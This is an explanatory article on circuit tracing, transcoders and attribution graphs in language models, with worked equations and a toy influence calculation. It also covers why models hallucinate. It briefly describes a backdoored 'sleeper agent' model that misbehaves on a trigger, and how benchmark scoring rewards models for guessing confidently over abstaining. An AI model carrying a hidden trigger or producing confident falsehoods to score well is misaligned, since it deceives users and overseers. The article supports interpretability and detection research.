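# Attribution graphs, circuit tracing and hallucination neurons in large language models

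## What does it mean to trace a circuit in a language model?

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a large language model got from a particular prompt to a particular output. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but they have no readable account of what those numbers do together. Circuit tracing tries to provide one for a single prompt at a time, as a diagram called an attribution graph. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs. One reason to want these diagrams is that language models hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Other researchers study hallucination by looking for individual neurons whose activity predicts it.

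### From a prompt to the next word

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model at the AI company Anthropic the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model assigned a 65% probability to "basketball".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers, a vector. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

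$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). The formula leaves out some rescaling, but the point survives: the final vector is a sum, so one can ask how much each part of the model put into it. Tracing would be hopeless otherwise.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and it only moves it from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last token, "of", it can bring in information from "Jordan" or "sport". Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own weights over the earlier positions.

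The MLP layer handles one position at a time. With $x$ now standing for the residual stream after attention has made its addition, the layer computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron therefore does two things. It measures how well the current vector matches a fixed pattern, and it adds a fixed vector of its own to the residual stream, scaled by that measurement.

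After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

At some point in its computation, the model has to get from "Jordan" to "basketball". Geva and colleagues looked for where this kind of step happens in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of a few layers, then measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. They also converted the vector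 at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary words. By the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject, and most of this information came from the early MLP layers.

Roughly, early MLP layers add associations to the subject's position, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position, and attention heads in later layers then extract the association that fits the relation. Geva and colleagues found this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, but they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so this figure doesn't cover wrong answers.

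In the Jordan example, the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew has two main paths. One starts at "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball while suppressing football, and the other starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports attention heads that behave like the second path. They attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, almost regardless of the subject, although preliminary results suggest that this holds less well in larger models. Such heads explain why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates. A path like this could lead a model to confidently name a sport for an athlete it has learned nothing about.

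### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time therefore often fails. If each neuron responded to only one concept, such as basketball or celebrities, a list of active neurons would already partly explain what the model was doing.

The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. This is possible because, although a space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If each concept gets one of those directions, concepts interfere with each other, because activating one also looks like faintly activating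 others. This interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, since two concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

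*Toy Models of Superposition* itself said it was very unclear what to generalize from its toy models to real networks, and that caution still applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large models as a hypothesis. It cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Some researchers now doubt that neurons are as unreadable as all this implies, a dispute covered in a later section.

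Still, the hypothesis suggested a method that later work built on. If concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers can train a second, much wider network to find those directions. The first popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild vectors from inside the model using a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty that keeps only a few of them active at once. Each learned unit is called a feature. Many features track something people can name, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting them from models with billions of parameters. Like neurons, though, features can respond to unrelated things. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

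### From components to features: a short history of circuits

To explain a model's output, we need to know how its active features are connected as well as which ones are active. We can represent the model's computation as a graph, with parts of the model as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a piece of that graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular behavior.

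The idea comes from work on image models around 2020. In language models, the first nodes were whole components, usually attention heads, and the best-known result concerns induction heads. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. A good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. In a small two-layer model without MLP layers, two heads together make this prediction. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C now contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that information and so finds C. Similar studies followed, including one on how a model picks the right name as the recipient of an action, and other researchers automated the search. Barez and colleagues call this family of methods capability circuit discovery, in which the investigator collects many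 prompts that exercise one skill and looks for the smallest set of components that preserves it.

A single attention head or MLP layer plays many unrelated roles across different texts, so knowing that "the MLP in layer 9" matters explains little. Sparse autoencoder features are finer-grained, but they are hard to trace through MLP layers. Each feature is a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing one feature's effect on the next means going through all of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames would do so in another sentence.

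Dunefsky and colleagues imitated the MLP layer instead of decomposing its activations. Their transcoder reads the same input as the layer and learns to reproduce its output from a small number of active features. When the transcoder replaces the layer, one can calculate the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token. The effect is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a number that depends only on the learned weights, so that number is the same for every prompt. In a small blind comparison on a model of 410 million parameters, one person could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so the transcoder features were no harder to interpret in that test. They then used the method to re-examine a number-comparison circuit that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small.

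Anthropic took up the approach in two papers of March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers at once, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at that time one of the company's commercial models. Both papers present their findings as attribution graphs, in which the nodes are mostly features active on one prompt and each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. (The term has a second use: Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply it to their CAGE method, which links prompt tokens to generated tokens and does not directly interpret the model's internal computation.)

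### Active, predictive, causal

Claims about circuits and hallucination neurons differ considerably in strength but are often worded similarly, so it helps to distinguish them.

The weakest claim about a unit is that it is active. The "synergy" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", but that alone hardly makes it part of the reason the model produced "basketball".

A stronger claim is that a unit's activity predicts some property. The standard way to test this is with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read the property from a model's activations. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe one for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt and then misbehaves. The researchers built the probe from little more than contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated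 triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. That may be enough for an alarm, but it doesn't show that the model *uses* what the probe reads. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property.

To show that a model uses a unit, one has to intervene by changing the unit and observing the model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Michael Jordan" features, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the "sport" features changed comparatively little. Suppressing the "sport" features likewise changed the score a great deal and the "Michael Jordan" features comparatively little. This is decent evidence for two parallel paths, which observing activations alone could not have provided.

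Interventions can also mislead. If the behavior doesn't change, a backup pathway may have compensated for the missing part. If it does change, the intervention may have disturbed several features at once or acted through a pathway the model does not normally use. A circuit is necessary if removing it impairs the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior with everything outside it disabled. Few circuits are small and also pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behavior.

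### Why a model would make things up

Definitions of hallucination vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood. Other definitions include any output without grounding in the prompt or the training data, which could be true. Taxonomies also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. The paper opens with an extrinsic example. DeepSeek-V3, asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

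Their explanation needs no look inside the model. It has two halves, and the first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can double as a judge of them: call a statement valid if its probability exceeds some threshold. Now test the judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate as a judge:

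$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays the middle term is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small as well. A model can judge spelling well and rarely gets it wrong because spelling has patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a stylized version of the problem, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

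This bound applies to calibrated models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable, since a lookup table that returns "I don't know" for any question it doesn't contain never hallucinates. They argue that later training fails to teach models to abstain because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way.

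*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) updates this work with evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. The paper also tests a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This lowered both errors and accuracy in all four models.

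That experiment shows how much abstaining lowers a model's score under the usual scoring. It does not measure how far developers' pursuit of benchmark scores has made models guess, and OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the more modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing without directly causing hallucinations. The authors propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%. A model can follow such a rule only if something inside it tracks how likely its answer is to be right.

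## How is an attribution graph built?

To check whether a model tracks its own confidence, or takes any other step that people can name, researchers need a version of its computation whose parts they can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues build one in four stages. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, then replace those layers with it. Next, they hold the rest of the model fixed on a single prompt, so that each part's contribution to the next is a simple product. Finally, they compute these contributions and discard the unimportant ones. The remaining contributions form the attribution graph.

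### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has a set of features for each MLP layer of the model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, at the point where the MLP would read it. Call the vector at that point $x^{\ell}$, for layer $\ell$ and one token position. The transcoder multiplies it by a learned matrix, the encoder, and applies a function called JumpReLU to get the feature activations $f^{\ell}$:

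$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder belongs to one feature and is the direction that the feature responds to. Multiplying the row by $x^{\ell}$ gives a single number, the feature's pre-activation $h$. JumpReLU then compares $h$ with a threshold $\theta$, which each feature learns for itself:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

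If a feature's threshold is 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 gives an activation of 0, and a pre-activation of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.6. On any one token, only about a hundred out of millions of features exceed their thresholds and become active.

An ordinary transcoder feature has one output direction, which it adds to the imitation of its own layer's output. A CLT feature has a separate output direction for its own layer and for every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the features of that layer and all the layers before it:

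$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which features from layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$.

Researchers use a CLT because several MLP layers often seem to work on the same step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a CLT, a few features in layer 1 write directly to all the later layers, and the chain disappears. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it may omit steps that the original model takes.

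Training adjusts the encoders and decoders of all layers together, to minimize the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the imitation is from the real MLP outputs:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{m}^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

On its own, this loss would favor using as many features as possible on every token. The sparsity loss pushes the other way:

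$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $\lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature $i$'s output directions. Researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$.

*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method in miniature, points out two important details of this formula. First, if the penalty depended on activations alone, training could make it much lower without changing the outputs, by dividing every activation by ten and multiplying the output directions by ten. Multiplying by the length of the output directions prevents this. Second, the tanh function levels off near 1: $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, $\tanh(3)$ is 0.995 and $\tanh(6)$ is practically 1. A feature is therefore penalized for being active, but hardly any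 more for being *strongly* active.

The training data are the inputs and outputs of each MLP layer, recorded while the original model runs on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues trained the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, on about 3 billion tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used about 16 billion tokens. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses the resulting 30 million features.

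Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, partly because each feature has many output directions. In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT feature has on average $(L+1)/2$ of them, or 16.5 for a 32-layer model, where an ordinary transcoder feature has one. Ameisen and colleagues find that CLTs need fewer features overall, so for a given compute budget they do about as well as per-layer transcoders or better. They estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. University groups can train smaller ones. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight such chips. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to about 4.

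Researchers can't tell in advance how many features a given $\lambda$ will leave active, so they may have to train the transcoder several times. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix the number directly in *Cross-Layer TopK*. For each token, their method pools the features of all layers, ranks them by the size of their output and keeps the top 360. In the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 16 ended up with about 14 of these and the last layer with fewer than one on average, which fits with the middle layers being the hardest to imitate. Their transcoder left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, and 3% of its features had stopped activating altogether. A JumpReLU transcoder that used more features per token left 32% unexplained, and 41% of its features had stopped activating. But the comparison used a different sparsity penalty from the tanh formula above, so it isn't a direct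 test of the original training method.

The later stages do not require a CLT. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs from per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 features in each layer, because those were available for the Qwen-3 models it studies. Even raw neurons can serve as the units, as a later section discusses.

### Swapping out the MLP layers

A trained CLT can replace the MLP layers of the original model. At each layer, the CLT computes the activations of that layer's features and adds its reconstruction $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ to the residual stream in place of the MLP output. Attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model.

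The replacement model can run on any prompt, but its errors build up across layers. If the imitation at layer 3 is slightly off, the features at layer 4 receive a slightly wrong vector, unlike those the CLT was trained on, so their output is likely to be further off. By the last layer, these errors can change the most likely next token. This happened on about half of the test prompts, even with the best CLT for the 18-layer model. Because its answers often differ from the original model's, the replacement model is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

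For this reason, the graphs describe a corrected version called the *local* replacement model, which applies to only one prompt. To build it, researchers run the original model on that prompt, record everything it computes, and then make two changes to the replacement model.

The first is to add back whatever the CLT missed. Suppose that at some layer and token the real MLP output is (2.0, −1.0) and the features produce (1.7, −0.8). The difference, (0.3, −0.2), is added there as a fixed error term. With all the error terms in place, every later layer receives exactly the same input vector as in the original model.

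The other change is to fix the attention patterns (the heads' weights over the tokens) and the normalization at the values recorded from the original run. Normalization, which the formulas in the previous section omitted, divides a vector by a measure of its size before the vector enters a layer.

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original exactly, in every activation and every output score. A very poor transcoder would match just as well, but with much larger error terms. The match also doesn't show that the two models work by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

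### Why freezing makes the contributions add up

Fixing attention and normalization is meant to show how much each feature contributes. It isn't needed to correct the output, because the error terms already do that.

In a linear computation, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that do not depend on those inputs. If the output is $2a + 3b$, with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, then $a$ contributes 10 and $b$ contributes 3, for a total of 13. If the output is instead $a \times b$, there is no natural way to divide the output between $a$ and $b$. A language model contains many nonlinear steps, which fall into three groups.

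Transcoder features replace the nonlinear neurons in the MLP layers. Each active feature adds its output directions, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

Attention is nonlinear because a head calculates its weights from the vectors that it moves. Once the weights are frozen, the head's output is linear in those vectors. A head that puts a weight of 0.7 on the token "Digital" takes the vector there, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds 0.7 times the result at its own position. If a feature's contribution at "Digital" doubles, the head carries forward twice as much of it. In the unfrozen model, doubling the contribution might also change the 0.7. Because the weights are frozen, a graph can show what information attention moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

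Normalization is nonlinear because it divides a vector by its size, which depends on all of the vector's entries. When the size is fixed, normalization becomes division by a constant, which is linear.

The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU inside each feature. Everything before it is a weighted sum, so a feature's pre-activation is linear in the activations of earlier features. *One Nonlinearity Left* checked this on a toy network with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The contributions added up to each pre-activation to within about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The toy network had no attention, so the check did not cover the part of the argument that involves attention.

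This exactness holds only for the original run. If suppressing one feature pushes another below its threshold, the original edges no longer describe the computation.

### Nodes and edges

A graph contains four types of node:

- Output nodes stand for possible next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues add the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, fewer than three were enough.
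- Feature nodes stand for active features. A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes.
- Token nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, in the form of the vectors with which the model starts.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms, one for each layer and token position.

Edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method doesn't explain where the missing part came from.

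As in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues, the weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a second number, the virtual weight:

$$e_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight is how much the target's pre-activation would rise if the source's activation rose by 1, with everything frozen as above and no other feature responding. It is "virtual" because no such number is stored anywhere in the original model. One has to work it out from the direction in which the source writes, the direction that the target reads, and everything that happens in between:

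$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; r_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the source's output direction for layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the target's row of the encoder. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up every path through the frozen model from the source's output at layer $\ell$ to the target's input. Each step of a path either stays at the same token in the residual stream or moves to a later token through an attention head.

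If the two features are active on the same token and no attention is involved, $J_{\ell}$ only rescales, and the virtual weight mostly measures how well the source's output directions line up with the direction the target reads. If the source is on an earlier token, its effect must pass through attention, so the virtual weight depends on where the heads attended on this prompt. The virtual weight excludes paths through other features because those features have their own edges.

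Token and error nodes work the same way, except that they have no activation to multiply by and their fixed vectors replace the source's output. For an output node, $r_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. The subtraction makes sense because raising every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

Since everything before JumpReLU is linear, the pre-activation of a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

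$$h_t = \sum_{s} e_{s \to t}$$

A reader of the graph can therefore pick any feature and see a complete account of why it was active, with nothing left over. (The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues contain no constant bias terms. Those of Draye and colleagues do, and an encoder bias has to be added to the sum.)

Linearity also makes the calculation fast. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, a single backward pass from one target node gives the exact weights of all its incoming edges. This is the same procedure that computes gradients in training, and repeating it for each target node fills in the graph. Some earlier methods instead switched off one feature at a time and reran the model, which takes a separate run for every active feature.

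Long prompts can have too many active features for this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, and each graph then takes from a few seconds, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to a minute or two, for one with 14 billion. Transcoders are no longer a large obstacle for outsiders either, because the PyPI page for the *circuit-tracer* library lists ready-made ones for several families of open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

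### How a model completes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organization. The 18-layer model continued it with "DAG", to which it assigned a probability of 99.2%. The graph needs only one output node because that token alone covers more than 95% of the probability.

The graph has three main paths, one for each letter. Features for the word "Digital" are active on that token. They have edges to features on the last token that promote an acronym with a D in the right place, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say D_". Similarly, "Analytics" leads to "say _A" and "Group" leads to "say _G". These "say" features feed into features for larger pieces, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the output. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one,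 also raise the score.

The published graph also lists the inputs to individual features. One of the "say DA_" features on the last token has 35 inputs after pruning. The absolute values of their weights add up to about 1, so each is a share of the total. The largest input is a layer 1 feature for "digital", with a share of about 10%. Features labeled "Analytics" together contribute about 25%, and those labeled "Digital" about 16%. A few inputs are negative. For instance, a feature for short acronyms slightly lowers the activation.

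This supports the idea that the feature combines information from the two words. But the graph leaves about 14% of the input unexplained because it comes from error nodes, which include the third-largest single input.

The word "National" has little influence in the graph, possibly just because its letter is already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mostly affects where the model attends. The graph would not show this effect because their method freezes attention patterns.

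### Influence, worked out on a toy graph

An edge gives only the direct effect of one node on another. Many important effects take several steps, as when "Digital" raises "say D_", which raises "say DA_", which raises the output. To decide which nodes to keep, researchers need to measure each node's total influence over all such paths. A small invented example shows how to calculate it.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, T1 and T2, and only two features, F1 and F2, are active.

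- F1 receives 2.0 from T1, 0.5 from T2 and 0.5 from an error node.
- F2 receives 1.2 from F1 and 0.8 from T2.
- The output receives 3.0 from F2, 0.6 from F1 and 0.4 from another error node.

The pre-activation of F1 is the sum of its inputs, 3.0. If this is above F1's threshold, its activation is also 3.0. In that case, the virtual weight from F1 to F2 is 0.4, because the edge between them is 1.2 and 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2. F2 has a pre-activation of 2.0, and the output has a score of 4.0.

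The next step is to turn each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1. For F1, the shares are 2/3 from T1, 1/6 from T2 and 1/6 from the error node. For F2, they are 0.6 from F1 and 0.4 from T2. For the output, they are 0.75 from F2, 0.15 from F1 and 0.10 from the error node.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. F1 reaches the output in two ways. The direct edge has a strength of 0.15, and the path through F2 has a strength of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the total influence of F1 is 0.60. F1 matters mainly because of what it does to F2, which its direct edge to the output would not reveal. The same calculation for every node gives:

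| Node | Paths with one edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |
| T1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| T2 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| Error node feeding F1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every path begins at a token or an error node, so the totals for those four nodes add up to 1. The tokens account for 0.80 and the error nodes for 0.20, so a fifth of the influence on this output comes from something the graph cannot explain. The features' totals measure how much of the influence from the tokens and error nodes passes through each feature.

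A real graph has far too many paths to list, but matrices take care of them. Let $A$ be a table of all the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

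where $I$ is the identity matrix. In general, an infinite sum like this might not converge. Here it simply stops, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can go on forever. In the toy graph the longest path has three edges, so $A^4$ is zero. Then

$$(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + A^3) = I - A^4 = I$$

which means that $(I - A)^{-1}$ is exactly $I + A + A^2 + A^3$, and subtracting $I$ leaves the sum we wanted. The output's row of $B$ contains the numbers in the last column of the table. If a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

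The toy graph has only positive edges, but many edges in real graphs are negative, and the calculation usually ignores the sign. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its pre-activation is 1, but the calculation assigns the sources shares of 56% and 44%. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved in producing the output, and a node that suppresses the output can still have high influence.

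### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning shrinks the graph by removing nodes first and then edges.

The method ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest number of top nodes that together hold at least 80% of the total. In the toy graph, the six influences add up to 2.35, and 80% of that is 1.88. F2, F1 and T1 add up to 1.75, which is too little. Adding T2 brings the sum to 2.15, so the method keeps these four nodes and removes both error nodes.

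The method then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's own influence. A large input to an unimportant feature therefore gets a low score. The method keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total. In the toy graph, if the model gives its output a probability of 100%, the lowest-scoring edge, from T2 to F1, has about 5% of the total. All six remaining edges are therefore kept, though a 90% threshold would remove the edge from T2 to F1.

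Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. The pruned toy graph has no error nodes, although a fifth of the influence came from them. When Ameisen and colleagues measure how complete a pruned graph is, they count everything they removed as error. This avoids the problem in the scores, but the graph itself can still look complete.

They describe the thresholds of 80% and 98% as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a readable graph. The choice greatly affects the graph's size. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the usual 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same influence matrix, and also prunes nodes before edges, for diffusion models, which generate their output by gradually removing noise.

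With the usual thresholds, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features have no labels.

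## How do researchers read a graph and test what it says?

Researchers look at texts that activate each feature, give the feature a label, and merge features that play the same role. This turns the graph into a much simpler diagram. They then change some of those features in the original model and check whether the result matches what they predicted from the diagram. Labelling and merging the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

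### Labels and supernodes

To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect passages where the feature is strongly or weakly active. They also check which next tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely. Many features in early layers respond to one word and are easy to label. Many in late layers promote a particular next token, and by convention their labels begin with "say". A "Texas" feature is active where a text mentions Texas, while a "say Austin" feature is active just before the word "Austin" is likely to appear. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labeling them often requires looking at their connections in the graph as well.

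Even a good label may not reveal what a feature does on a particular prompt. Patel and colleagues list some features that are active when Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One responds to Texas and one to Dallas, as expected, but another responds to "capital" in the financial sense, and another promotes the word "governor".

Several features often play the same role in a graph. In the "DAG" graph from the previous section, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for that prompt, and all three features promote the same later features. Anthropic's researchers therefore group them into one node, called a supernode. They generally want a supernode's members to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Beyond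 that, they use judgment, and the grouping depends on the question they are studying.

Without supernodes, it would be hard to see what different graphs have in common. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Many narrower features each covered part of what a person would call one concept, "say during", and larger transcoders seemed to split it further.

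### From a diagram to an experiment

A diagram of supernodes describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. If it shows that A promotes B, B promotes C, and C promotes the output, researchers test it by suppressing A in the original model and checking whether C and the output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before they measure any effects, so they can't redraw the diagram to fit the results.

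The test leaves out B because a fall in B may confirm nothing. Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers, so the researchers have to choose a last layer for the intervention. Up to that layer, they hold the MLP outputs at values that include the change, and they keep attention patterns fixed throughout. Direct effects within this range therefore agree with the graph by construction. After the chosen layer, the original MLP layers respond to the change, and their response can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

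Researchers rarely suppress a feature by setting it to zero, because they often have to set it to a negative multiple of its original activation to change the output. They suspect this is because a supernode, which is a group of related features, captures only part of the mechanism. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a supernode can steer the output in the predicted direction than of how much it normally contributes.

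The three cases below are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

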